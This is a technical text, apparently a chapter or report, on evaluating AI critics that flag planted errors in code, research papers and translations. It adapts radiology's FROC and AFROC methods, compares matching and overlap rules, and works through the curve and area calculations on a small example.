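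Even well-chosen planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones. In the database study, checks by a model judge stopped 70% to 90% of planted errors, while the full scoring system stopped only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model produced on its own. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* recommends reporting the two kinds of result side by side.

### A rating scale with no "no"

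A flag is already a claim that something may be wrong, so its scale needs only the suspicious part of the five-point scale for whole outputs. Adapted to critique, the comparison in *The FROC paradigm* looks like this:

| Rating of a whole output | Rating of a flag |
|---|---|
| 1: definitely no error | No flag |
| 2: probably no error | 1: just possibly an error |
| 3: possibly an error | 2: possibly an error |
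| 4: probably an error | 3: probably an error |
| 5: definitely an error | 4: definitely an error |

Some raters take a flag rating of 1 to mean "definitely not an error". To apply that meaning literally, they would have to put a 1 on every correct line of the program. They tend to leave a single 1 instead, to show that they have nothing more to report, and the scorer counts it as a false flag.

This can badly distort the result. Suppose the critic that flagged 6 of 40 clean programs found half of the planted errors and rated all its real suspicions 2 or higher. If it also gives each of the other 34 clean programs a 1 to mean "no error here", its false-positive rate at the lowest cutoff rises from 0.15 to 1. The area under its AFROC curve falls by about 0.21, although its real suspicions are unchanged.

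Some radiology studies depart from the one-sided scale. In *Personal and Network Dynamics in Performance of Knowledge Workers*, radiologists located cancers using a scale where 1 meant complete confidence that the case was normal. In *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection*, readers rated lesions from 2 to 5, where 2 meant a benign finding that needed no action. In a critique, the equivalent of a benign finding is a harmless quibble about style. A critic may be more confident about a quibble than about a serious error, so the form should ask for severity and confidence separately.

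Practice helps people use the scale properly. In *A virtual imaging study of microcalcification detection performance in digital breast tomosynthesis*, three medical physicists first worked through 60 training cases, half of them without a target, and got feedback on their mistakes. They rated each suspected target from 1 to 4 and moved on to the next case if they saw none. For a model, the prompt can define each rating and include a clean example whose correct answer is an empty list.

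A four-level rating scale gives at most four points on the curve and produces many ties. A tie between a hit and a false flag doesn't show which deserved more confidence. The FDA suggests finer scales, such as a 7-point or 100-point scale.

A cap on the number of flags does more damage. If a program has five errors and the critic may raise only three flags, it can find at most 60% of the errors. The cap also removes the least confident flags, so the researcher can't reconstruct that part of the curve. Some radiologists work under a similar constraint, a limit on how many patients they may recall for more tests. *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography* found that such limits significantly changed sensitivity, specificity and ROC area, but not the JAFROC figure of merit. This is mildly reassuring, but a non-significant result doesn't rule out an effect, and the radiologists'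 limit applied to patients rather than marks.

Without a cap on flags, the prompt has to discourage guessing by stating a penalty for false ones. *The FROC paradigm* describes a hypothetical observer who can't see the target and earns a dollar for each hit. This observer marks everything if false marks carry no penalty, but nothing if each one brings a dollar fine. On the invoice program, flagging all 60 lines would catch both bugs but also produce 58 false flags. Every critic should be told the same penalty for a false flag. The rest of the prompt should stay fixed too, since *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that more detailed prompts can push models towards finding faults in correct code.

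### Getting ratings from a model

A large share of a model's flags may be false. Alamr, Altuwaijri and colleagues (2026), in *Thakaa at AlexandriaX-2026*, found that 51.7% of the passages their translation checker flagged in a development test matched no real error. Useful ratings would rank the real errors near the top. They needn't be accurate probabilities, because the curve depends only on their order.

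The simplest method is to ask for a number with each flag. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) asks for a number from 0 to 1 for one word of a translation at a time. The number measures confidence that the word is *correct*, so a researcher would have to reverse the scale to use it for flags.

Most of the evidence on stated confidence concerns a model's own answers rather than its flags, and it's mixed. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), Gemma's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an ROC area of 0.74. The probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer did about as well, at 0.76. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, got areas between 0.62 and 0.81 from such probabilities with two small models on trivia questions. But *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a series of tests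 that classed stated confidence as an invalid signal in all seven frontier models tested. A 100-point scale also doesn't help if a critic rates nearly every flag 95, and stated numbers do tend to bunch together, as Qwen's did around 94 in the restaurant study.

A researcher could instead ask for flags in order, starting with the most serious suspicion. There is little published evidence on ranking flags this way. The first flag in every list gets the top rank, whether it is a weak complaint about a clean program or a definite bug in a flawed one. Rank is useful for breaking ties within an output, but it can't replace a rating that means the same thing across outputs.

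The third method is to run the critic several times and count how often each flag appears. If ten reviews of the invoice program flag line 12 nine times and line 47 once, those counts become the ratings. Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026), in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, ran five Claude configurations five times each on ten small JavaScript projects. They compared the reported security flaws with those found by Snyk Code, their own company's scanner. Of the 158 findings that matched the scanner's, 134 (85%) recurred in all five runs. Of the 161 that didn't match, 22 (14%) recurred in all five runs and 80 appeared just once.

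Using those counts as a rating would give an ROC area between 0.83 and 0.92, depending on how often the other 24 matched findings recurred. That looks better than stated confidence, but the comparison is biased toward recurrence, because an unmatched finding had to return at the same file and line to count as a repeat, while a matched one needed only the same type of vulnerability. Some unmatched findings were probably also real. All 25 runs on one project reported a database vulnerability that the scanner had missed. On another project, all 25 runs reported a database vulnerability in a function that only printed its input, and a mistake repeated in every run like this gets the highest possible rating.

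Real errors can also have low counts. *SWR-Bench* (2025) found only 27 real code-review defects that one model caught in all five of its runs. Using different models doesn't solve this. In *AACR-Bench* (2026), only 11 valid review comments came from three models, and a large share came from just one. Recurrence partly measures how easy an error is to find, so a subtle bug may get the same low count as a one-off hallucination.

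Repeated runs can also change what the study measures. Ten pooled runs will usually find more errors and raise more false flags than one run, so they amount to a different critic. If the product will run the critic once, the researcher should score the flags from one run and use the other runs only to rate those flags, with the critic's stated confidence to break ties.

Changing the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, doesn't replace any of these methods. Cacioli tested whether temperature would act like a reporting threshold, changing how readily a model commits to an answer but not how well it distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Temperature changed both, and from the lowest setting to the highest, the ROC area rose by 0.07 to 0.15 even as the models' answers became less accurate.

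## Deciding whether a flag hits a planted error

Once the critics have returned their flags, someone has to sort them into hits and false flags. The invoice critic's flag was easy to sort because it named line 12, exactly where the researcher had put a bug. The critic could instead have named line 11, or line 44, where the bug makes the program print a total that is too low. A rule that requires the exact line would then deny the critic a hit and also count a false flag against it.

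### How close is close enough

Two radiologists who see the same tumour rarely click on the same pixel. Scorers therefore accept any mark within a set distance, called the acceptance radius, of the lesion's centre. For round lesions, *The FROC paradigm* suggests a radius equal to the lesion's diameter, so any mark within 10 mm of the centre of a 10 mm lesion is a hit. Bunch's group accepted marks within about 1 mm of their drilled holes.

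Chakraborty warns against applying such a rule rigidly. A radiologist and a surgeon can deal with the same lesion without agreeing on its exact centre, so "close enough" depends on what the finding is for. When a mark is ambiguous, Chakraborty advises asking a radiologist who isn't a reader in the study. In a critique study, the outside judge shouldn't know which critic raised the flag, because a judge with discretion could favour one critic over another.

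Even a sensible choice of radius affects the score. Widening the radius turns some false flags into hits, although no reader has seen anything new. *Spatial Localization Accuracy of Radiologists in Free-Response Studies* (2007) addresses this by separating *perceptual hits*, which readers mark because they saw the lesion, from *perceptual misses*, which they mark because they saw something else that looked like one. It uses a three-parameter model of how each kind of mark is distributed around lesion centres to estimate the most probable number of each from the observed distances.

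As a simplified example, suppose 40 marks fall within 10 mm of a lesion's centre and 15 more fall between 20 and 30 mm away. The outer ring has five times the area of the inner circle, so if stray marks are spread evenly, about three of the 40 inner marks are strays and about 37 came from seeing the lesion. Nobody can tell which three, but the estimate no longer depends on a chosen radius. In the 2007 study, the method suggested that mammographers outperformed residents and that residents in their first and second rotations did equally well, though the dataset was small and the results were preliminary.

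Text has no good equivalent of distance in millimetres. Line 13 may belong to a different function from line 12, while line 44 may print the result of a bug on line 12. The statistical model therefore doesn't carry over to text, but researchers can still score flags under both a strict and a loose rule and check whether the critics' ranking changes. They can also estimate how many hits would happen by chance.

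### FLAWS: 713 errors in research papers

*FLAWS* has one of the most fully documented matching rules in AI critique. The researchers started with 623 papers accepted at the machine-learning conference ICML 2025. They chose papers first posted after January 2025 so that the models under test were less likely to have seen them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5 each listed a paper's main claims and rewrote one or more passages to undermine each claim. The rewritten paper still had to read coherently, and the error had to be detectable from the text alone.

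Most of these errors did not survive the filters:

| Errors remaining after each step | Planted by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Planted by GPT 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 4,025 | 9,154 |
| Removing edits that introduce no real error | 4,008 | 9,105 |
| Removing errors the model judges too easy | 3,373 | 1,722 |
| Removing edits that don't match the paper's source text | 2,971 | 1,358 |
| Removing errors the same model finds when it searches | 1,560 | 632 |
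| Removing papers that no longer compile | 1,287 | 468 |
| Keeping one error per paper | 448 | 265 |

An error was "too easy" if a language model reading the PDF would find it more than about 20% of the time. When people checked 59 errors from each model, they judged 53 of Gemini's and 57 of GPT 5's to be valid scientific errors.

A changed passage can make other passages wrong, so the researchers asked the planting model to list those too. One paper studies groups of reviewers who conspire to be assigned each other's submissions. In the original, a reviewer's bid on a paper doubles the score that decides the assignment. Gemini changed the formula so that a bid adds only 0.1, which is too little to support the paper's claim that conspirators obtain up to 30% of the papers they want. The altered sentence and five other passages count as the error, and most of those five report the conspirators'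 success.

Critics received the PDF and returned up to ten excerpts, starting with the most serious. No excerpt could be longer than the longest listed passage. Without these limits, a critic could have quoted the entire paper and been certain to include the error.

An excerpt is a hit if it passes either of two tests. One is a similarity score above 0.5, and the other is a language model's verdict that the excerpt and a listed passage come from the same place. The similarity score uses the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of words that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. For a listed passage *x* and an excerpt *y*,

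*S*(*x*, *y*) = 1 − distance(*x*, *y*) / (number of words in the longer text).

The scorer also compares each text with every run of consecutive sentences in the other and keeps the best score. A critic that quotes three sentences that include the altered one therefore gets the full score for that sentence.

### One match by hand

Grok 4 found the altered formula in the conspiracy paper with the sixth of its seven excerpts. It quoted the right sentence in full, but from the PDF, whereas the listed passage is in LaTeX, the code from which the PDF was made. Splitting both versions at the spaces gives these counts:

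| Part of the sentence | Words in listed passage | Words in excerpt | Words that match | Edits needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening words | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Formula | 12 | 11 | 1 (the equals sign) | 11 |
| Where the formula came from | 19 | 19 | 19 | 0 |
| Citation | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 37 | 39 | 25 | 15 |

The similarity is 1 − 15/39 = 0.615, which agrees with the published 0.62 and clears the cutoff. Differences in notation therefore lower a perfect quotation's score by over a third. The language-model judge did worse, classifying this excerpt as a non-match.

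The margin is also fragile. If Grok had quoted only the formula, the part that is wrong, turning one text into the other would have taken 36 edits. The score would have been 1 − 36/37 = 0.03, and the hit would have depended on the judge. Converting both texts to the same format before comparing them would remove much of this problem.

To check the combined rule, annotators decided by hand whether each of five critics had found the error in a sample of papers. Two people made each of 285 decisions and disagreed on 32. Their Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement score on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.73. The automated rule's alpha against the human decisions was 0.93, but this covers only the 253 decisions on which the two people agreed, so it excludes the contested cases, where a matching rule is most needed.

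The combined rule did worse in an earlier pilot, where manual inspection found 42 hits in 190 attempts. The rule caught 90% of those hits, but only 68% of the hits it awarded were real. These percentages imply that it awarded about 56 hits, which would put the measured hit rate at about 29% when the true rate was 22%.

### FLAWS results and newer models

The main results count an error as found if any of a critic's first *k* excerpts matches it:

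| Critic | Found with 1 flag | Found with up to 3 | Found with up to 10 | Typical number of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% | 9 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% | 9 |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% | 4 or 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% | 4 |

Grok and DeepSeek are level at three flags, and DeepSeek is nearly 12 points ahead at ten. Much of that lead comes from DeepSeek raising about twice as many flags. The benchmark doesn't penalize false flags, so the extra ones can't lower its score.

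No one has published a rerun of *FLAWS* with newer models, but three studies have planted errors in papers and tested later models. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) altered papers from eight fields and compared a single prompt with OpenAIReview, a program that has a model read a paper passage by passage while keeping a running summary. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) planted 357 errors in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning. The figures from that study are for single models with long, detailed instructions.

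| Planted errors found | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, single prompt | 59.8% | 54.3% (version 4.7) | not tested |
| Nguyen and colleagues, OpenAIReview | 71.6% | 68.1% (4.7) | not tested |
| Litvak | 71% | 52% (4.8) | 42% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 61.3% | 53.3% (4.7) | 37.3% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 81.1% | 72.2% (4.7) | 51.1% |

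These rates are far above GPT 5's 39.1%, but model progress explains only part of the gap. *FLAWS* discarded every error that the planting model could find, and it stopped counting at ten flags. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, about 51 per paper. Claude Opus 4.8 made 227 and found fewer errors, but 23% of its comments matched an error, compared with 14% of GPT-5.5's.

The newer studies also match by meaning more than by wording. Litvak used a language model to check whether each comment precisely matched a planted error, and spot-checked a few cases. Zubeldia and colleagues asked three models from different companies whether a review had detected each error, and took the majority answer. All three gave the same answer 93.5% of the time. But models trained on similar material can make the same mistakes, and the human check covered only one paper.

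### Overlap rules from translation and hallucination research

Researchers who mark mistranslated words or unsupported claims face the same matching problem and have several competing rules for it. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) compares six. The differences between the rules are easiest to see with a 100-character planted error and two flags. One flag covers half of the error and nothing else, and the other covers all of it plus another 100 characters.

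| Rule | What it rewards | Short flag | Long flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Identical boundaries | 0 | 0 |
| Character F1 | Harmonic mean of the share of the flag that is right and the share of the error covered | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Intersection over union | Shared characters divided by all characters in either text | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| DetEval-1D | Covering at least 80% of the error, with at least 40% of the flag inside it | 0 | 1 |
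| Span Coverage F1 | Lying entirely inside the error | 1 | 0 |

The sixth rule, CLEval-1D, also counts characters but deducts a little when several flags share one error or one flag spans several.

Scores on real annotations also diverge by metric. Belikova and Rykov took 154 model outputs in which several people had marked the hallucinated text. They treated one person's marks as the critic's and compared them with everything the others had marked. Exact matching gave an average score of 0.07, DetEval-1D 0.24, character F1 0.57 and Span Coverage F1 0.75. All four scores come from the same human judgments, so 0.57 on one benchmark can't be compared with 0.75 on another that uses a different metric.

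Belikova and Rykov propose Span Coverage F1, which suits critics that flag the exact wrong word in a longer wrong sentence. But flagging a single character in each error also earns a perfect score. In their test, such flags covered only 3.1% of the marked text, and the researchers recommend reporting an overlap score alongside Span Coverage F1.

Overlap scores have a weakness too, because critics can raise them without finding more errors. In the translation contest that Alamr and colleagues won, half of the score depended on character overlap. GPT-5.5 tended to mark only the wrong word, so the team used a small second model to widen its flags. This raised the overall score from 0.469 to 0.479 before the team added any new flags.

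To plot a free-response curve, the scorer has to convert each graded overlap score into a yes or no. A practical rule for critiques is to accept any flag that overlaps the listed passage, provided that the flag is short and its explanation fits the error. Partial overlap is acceptable because a programmer, for example, doesn't need the exact boundaries of a bug.

These scores also work poorly on clean outputs. If nobody marked an error and the critic raised no flag, precision and recall are both zero divided by zero, so the scorer has to adopt a convention. If the critic raised any flag, the usual translation score is zero. *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (Lyu, Song and colleagues, 2025) objects that one minor flag on a perfect translation then scores no better than ten serious ones.

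Their alternative, SoftF1, gives each character a severity: 1 for a major error, 0.5 for a minor one and 0 otherwise. Let *L* be the length of the translation in characters, *C* the critic's total severity, *H* the human's total severity, and *D* the total difference between their severities, summed character by character. Soft precision is 1 − *D*/(*L* + *C*), soft recall is 1 − *D*/(*L* + *H*), and SoftF1 is their harmonic mean. On a clean translation of 50 characters, raising no flags scores 1, a minor flag on four characters scores 0.96, and a major flag on 40 characters scores 0.29.

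That solves the problem for clean outputs but creates one for flawed outputs. If the same translation has a major error five characters long, a critic that flags nothing scores 0.90, because SoftF1 measures how similar two annotations are and most of any translation is correct. Free-response scoring needs no special convention. A clean output without flags adds one to the number of outputs and nothing to the number of false flags. On a flawed output, a critic that flags nothing gets no credit for finding errors.

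### Duplicate, broad and badly explained flags

Suppose the invoice critic flags line 12 with a rating of 90 because the loop skips the last item, and line 44 with a rating of 95 because the total comes out too low. Both flags are about the same bug. The critic should get one hit, with a rating of 95, and the scorer should drop the other flag instead of counting it as false. Chakraborty describes the same practice for detection software, which often marks one spot several times. Designers merge the overlapping marks and keep the highest rating, even if a lower-rated mark was closer to the lesion.

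Repeated false complaints should also count only once. Otherwise a critic that repeats a correct finding three times isn't penalized, while one that repeats a mistake three times gets three false flags. The fairest procedure is to merge duplicates before anyone knows which flags match planted errors. OpenAIReview merges comments about the same issue before it returns them. Different complaints about the same line should stay separate.

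A single comment can also cover two planted errors. If the comment reads "the loop on line 12 stops early, and line 31 subtracts the discount twice", the scorer should split it into two flags with the same rating. If it names only the loop but gives the location as lines 10 to 35, it earns credit only for the loop. DetEval-1D gives 0.8 credit for each such merged match, but a fraction of a hit has no obvious meaning when counting the errors a critic found.

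A flag can have the right location and the wrong explanation. Suppose line 12 contains a planted error in a loop's range, and a critic flags the line because the loop is slow. *FLAWS* would count that as a hit, since its judge compares only the excerpts and has instructions not to assess the error itself. For most purposes, it is better to count a flag as a hit only if a competent programmer who acted on the comment would fix the bug. "This loop's range looks wrong" passes this test, even without a full diagnosis, but "this loop is slow" fails and counts as a false flag unless the loop really is slow. Reporting the location-only score as well shows how often the critic found the right location but gave the wrong explanation.

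A comment such as "the totals go wrong somewhere between lines 1 and 40" covers both bugs but doesn't help anyone find them. The researcher can set a maximum flag length in advance, as *FLAWS* did, or count a 40-line flag as eight flags of five lines each, which penalizes the critic for flagging more lines.

### The critic that guesses

Chakraborty imagines an observer who earns a dollar for each hit and is looking for the sun on a planet where it can be anywhere in the sky and cloud hides it completely. The whole sphere of sky measures 4π steradians, the unit of solid angle, and the sun covers a small part of it, Ω. Covering the sky takes 4π/Ω marks, about 185,000 for a sun that would look as large as ours. An observer who marks half of these positions finds the sun half the time. On average, guessing therefore produces a straight line on the FROC plot, from no marks and no hits to 4π/Ω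 false marks and a certain hit.

In a program, the corresponding number is the total number of lines divided by the number of lines within reach of one flag. For the 60-line invoice program, it depends heavily on the matching rule:

| A flag is a hit if it is | Lines within reach | Flags needed to cover the program | Chance that three random, non-overlapping flags find a given bug |
|---|---|---|---|
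| On the exact line | 1 | 60 | 5% |
| Within 2 lines | 5 | 12 | 25% |
| Within 7 lines | 15 | 4 | 75% |

Under the loosest rule, a critic that understood nothing would find three bugs out of four with as many flags as the invoice critic. A tolerance of seven lines might be reasonable in a 5,000-line program, but here it makes the score nearly meaningless.

Listing several passages for one error has a similar effect. If a paper has 300 sentences, ten sentences picked at random will include a particular altered sentence 3% of the time. When six sentences are listed for the error, as in the conspiracy paper, the chance of including at least one rises to about 19%. That is well below GPT 5's 39.1%, but too high to ignore.

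Real critics return to passages that attract criticism, such as bold claims in an abstract, and may flag them whether or not they contain a planted error. The critic's flags on the original version of the output are therefore a better baseline than random guessing. If the critic flags the same passage for the same reason before and after the error is planted, the hit is not evidence that it noticed the error.

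*Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) planted flaws in descriptions of climate-policy research. Claude Opus 4.8 detected all 22 flaws that involved rewritten text, which would be a perfect score on a benchmark without clean versions of the descriptions. But it also reported a medium or high risk on the clean version in 18 of those 22 pairs.

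### Omissions and knock-on errors

Some of the worst errors in a text are omissions, and a critic can't quote a deleted sentence, whereas a lesion always has a location in the image. Litvak turned to deletions because the errors in a first version of the benchmark were too easy. Together, the systems caught 93 of the 100 errors, and the other seven were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the details of preregistration (the public record of a study's plan) and the statement that the researchers had reported every measure. No system flagged either omission. Litvak compares this with AbsenceBench, an earlier test in which models struggled to identify deleted passages even when given the original document.

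Text similarity doesn't work for matching a flag to an omission. Before the study starts, the researcher should write down what is missing and every place where a critic could reasonably point. If someone deletes the check for an empty list from the invoice program, those places include the spot where the check was and the division that now fails when the list is empty. A comment on the whole program should also count if it names the missing check.

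The scorer also needs a rule for comments that say an assumption can't be verified. When the paper leaves out the evidence for the assumption, such a comment is correct and should count as a hit. It is a false flag if the evidence is plainly in the paper. It also makes sense to report results for omissions separately, because a critic that finds most altered sentences may still miss most of the removed ones.

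Knock-on errors create the opposite problem, too many locations. As with step labels, a critic can then get credit for the same mistake many times. If the bug on line 12 makes five lines give a wrong result and each counts as an error, a critic that flags all five but misses the double discount on line 31 scores five out of six, even though it found only one of the two bugs.

The solution is to treat all the passages that one planted change makes wrong as a single error. A flag on any of them can count as the hit, and further flags on the others are duplicates. *FLAWS* uses its lists of passages this way. The critic's explanation must also match the planted error. For example, a critic that objects to the conspiracy paper's 30% claim because the sample is small has flagged a listed passage without identifying the error in the formula.

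### Real flaws that nobody planted

Unlike a phantom with drilled holes, research papers and programs contain flaws that nobody planted, such as the hidden defects in Farrag's supposedly correct programs. Simple matching counts a flag on one of these flaws as false. To measure the scale of the problem, Zubeldia and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on 15 machine-learning papers in which they had planted nothing, then checked its flags with model judges and computer calculations.

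| GPT-5.5 on machine-learning papers | One-sentence prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found in the altered copies | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Flags on the 15 unaltered papers | 131 | 69 |
| Flags per unaltered paper | 8.7 | 4.6 |
| Clearly false flags | 12 | 9 |
| Clearly false flags per unaltered paper | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Share of flags that were clearly false | 9.2% | 13.0% |

Simple matching would have counted all 131 flags as false, when only 12 were clearly false, and placed the critic more than ten times too far to the right on an FROC plot. The true number of false flags is probably somewhat above 12, because some of the other 119 were ambiguous. Under simple matching, the detailed prompt would also have appeared to nearly halve the false flags, but the clearly false ones fell only from 12 to 9.

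The distortion is worst for good critics. Suppose two critics review 40 supposedly clean programs and a set of flawed programs with 20 planted errors. Each critic finds 12 of the planted errors and raises one mistaken flag on each of four clean programs. Eight of the other supposedly clean programs each contain a real bug that nobody knew about. Critic A finds all eight bugs and critic B finds none. Both critics rate real bugs 90 and mistaken flags 30.

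| | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| **Unplanted bugs counted as false flags** | | |
| Errors hit | 12 of 20 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Clean programs flagged | 12 of 40 (30%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Area under the AFROC curve | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| **Unplanted bugs added to the list of errors** | | |
| Errors hit | 20 of 28 (71%) | 12 of 28 (43%) |
| Clean programs flagged | 4 of 32 (12.5%) | 4 of 32 (12.5%) |
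| Area under the AFROC curve | 0.84 | 0.68 |

Critic A is the better critic, but it scores lower than critic B until someone reads its flags. Raising the rating cutoff doesn't help, because critic A is as confident about the unplanted bugs as about the planted ones. At a cutoff of 90, where the curves begin, critic A flags 20% of the clean programs and critic B flags none.

The most direct remedy is again to have someone read the unmatched flags, this time without knowing which critic raised them. Models can do some of this work. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with experts on whether a review comment was correct 87.9% of the time, compared with 85.8% between two experts. Agreement on whether a comment was significant was only 56.7% and 59.9% respectively, so a study that excludes trivial complaints needs a precise definition of "trivial".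 Checkers also need suitable tools. Zubeldia and colleagues used algebra software to test the mathematical flags on the machine-learning papers and found that 67% were clearly false, compared with 3% of general flags.

Confirmed flaws can then join the list of errors, as in the lower half of the table. *PRISM* (2026) builds its whole list this way, by pooling the valid flaws that any of its reviewers raised. The model that verifies the flaws doesn't see who raised each one or how many reviewers did. A pooled list still omits any flaw that every critic missed, and it puts a critic that joins later at a disadvantage until someone checks its new findings.

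If there is no money to check the unmatched flags, they should remain unjudged. Litvak did this because the psychology papers had flaws besides the planted ones. Researchers can then report how many planted errors each critic found and how many comments it made, but they can't draw an FROC or AFROC curve because the number of false flags is unknown.

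## Computing the curves and areas from one small dataset

Once every flag is marked as a hit or a false flag, the curves and areas for eight short programs are easy to compute by hand. In the dataset below, a critic rated its flags from 1 (just possibly an error) to 4 (definitely an error). The scorer has already merged duplicates and checked that the false flags really are false.

| Program | Planted errors | Ratings of hits | Errors missed | Ratings of false flags |
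|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4, 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | none | 1 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 | none |
| D | 2 | 4, 1 | 0 | none |
| E | 0 | none | 0 | none |
| F | 0 | none | 0 | 1 |
| G | 0 | none | 0 | 3, 2 |
| H | 0 | none | 0 | none |

Programs A to D contain eight planted errors in total, and programs E to H contain none. The critic found five of the eight errors and raised five false flags. Its worst result was on program B, where it missed the only error and flagged a correct line as a definite error.

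### The counts behind the curves

Three of the curves need only four fractions. For a cutoff *t*, the chapter *Empirical plots from FROC data*, from Chakraborty's online textbook, defines them as follows (the abbreviations are radiology's):

- False flags per output (NLF) = false flags rated *t* or higher ÷ all outputs
- Fraction of errors hit (LLF) = hits rated *t* or higher ÷ all planted errors
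- Fraction of clean outputs flagged (FPF) = clean outputs with a flag rated *t* or higher ÷ all clean outputs
- Fraction of flawed outputs flagged (TPF) = flawed outputs with any flag rated *t* or higher ÷ all flawed outputs

| Cutoff | False flags per output | Errors hit | Clean outputs flagged | Flawed outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/8 = 0.125 | 2/8 = 0.25 | 0/4 = 0 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
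| 3 | 2/8 = 0.25 | 3/8 = 0.375 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 2 | 4/8 = 0.5 | 4/8 = 0.5 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 4/4 = 1 |
| 1 | 5/8 = 0.625 | 5/8 = 0.625 | 2/4 = 0.5 | 4/4 = 1 |

Each curve plots one of these columns against another. The FROC curve plots errors hit against false flags per output. It starts at (0, 0), passes through (0.125, 0.25), (0.25, 0.375) and (0.5, 0.5), and ends at (0.625, 0.625).

Nobody can draw the rest of it, because how far it would continue to the right depends on suspicions that the critic never reported.

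The area under the FROC curve is the total area of four strips, one between each pair of neighbouring points. Each strip's area is its width times its average height, which gives 0.016 + 0.039 + 0.109 + 0.070 = 0.234. That number has no natural scale because the horizontal axis has no upper limit.

### The inferred ROC

An ROC curve needs one rating per program, so each program takes the rating of its highest-rated flag. *Choosing an appropriate figure of merit*, another chapter by Chakraborty, explains that averaging the ratings instead would be invalid because they are ordered labels. A 4 means more suspicion than a 2, but not twice as much. Chakraborty also argues from common sense that a case with marks rated 80, 30 and 15 should have an overall rating of 80.

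A program with no flags gets a rating of minus infinity (−∞), which ranks it below any program with a flag. The flawed programs A to D therefore have ratings of 4, 4, 2 and 4, and the clean programs E to H have −∞, 1, 3 and −∞.

The curve plots the fraction of flawed programs flagged against the fraction of clean programs flagged. It rises from (0, 0) to (0, 0.75), passes through (0.25, 0.75), (0.25, 1) and (0.5, 1), and then runs straight to (1, 1). The area under it can be computed with the pair-counting method that Hanley and McNeil used for their CT patients. There are 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of a flawed and a clean program. Programs A, B and D outrank all four clean programs, and C outranks all but G, so the flawed program ranks higher in 15 pairs. The area is 15/16 = 0.938.

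The area of 15/16 makes the critic look better than it is, because four of the 15 wins belong to program B and all four come from the flag on the sound line. Without that flag, B would tie with E and H and lose to F and G, for one point instead of four, and the area would fall to 12/16 = 0.75. A confident complaint about the wrong line therefore raised the critic's ROC area by 0.188.

### The AFROC, counted in pairs

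The AFROC curve takes its vertical axis from the FROC curve and its horizontal axis from the ROC curve. Its points are (0, 0.25), (0.25, 0.375), (0.25, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.625). A straight line again joins the last point to (1, 1).

Its area also comes from counting pairs, but now each planted error competes separately. An error has the rating of the flag that hit it, or −∞ if the critic missed it. Its opponent is the highest false flag on a clean program. The error earns 1 point if it has the higher rating, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise:

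AFROC area = (1 / *K*₁*L*) × Σᵢ Σⱼ ψ(*f*ᵢ, *r*ⱼ)

Here *K*₁ is the number of clean outputs and *L* is the number of planted errors. *f*ᵢ is the highest rating on clean output *i*, *r*ⱼ is the rating of planted error *j*, and ψ is the value 1, ½ or 0.

| Planted error | Against E (−∞) | Against F (1) | Against G (3) | Against H (−∞) | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, hit at 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
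| A, hit at 3 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 | 3.5 |
| A, missed | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| B, missed | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| C, hit at 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| C, missed | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| D, hit at 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| D, hit at 1 | 1 | ½ | 0 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Total | 6.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 6.5 | 20 |

The area is 20/32 = 0.625. It estimates the chance that a randomly chosen planted error outranks everything the critic flagged on a randomly chosen clean program, counting ties as half.

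Most of the drop from 0.938 comes from the missed errors. In the ROC count, a program needs only one highly rated flag, right or wrong, so the misses in A and C don't lower the score, and the false flag in B hides the miss there. In the AFROC count, each missed error scores just 1 point out of 4. B's false flag adds no points, but it doesn't lower the total either, because errors are compared only with clean programs.

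### The same area from the curve

Measuring the area under the plotted curve should give the same answer. Vertical steps have no width, so only three strips contribute:

| Strip | Width | Average height | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.25) to (0.25, 0.375) | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.078 |
| (0.25, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.625) | 0.25 | 0.5625 | 0.141 |
| (0.5, 0.625) to (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.8125 | 0.406 |
| Total | | | 0.625 |

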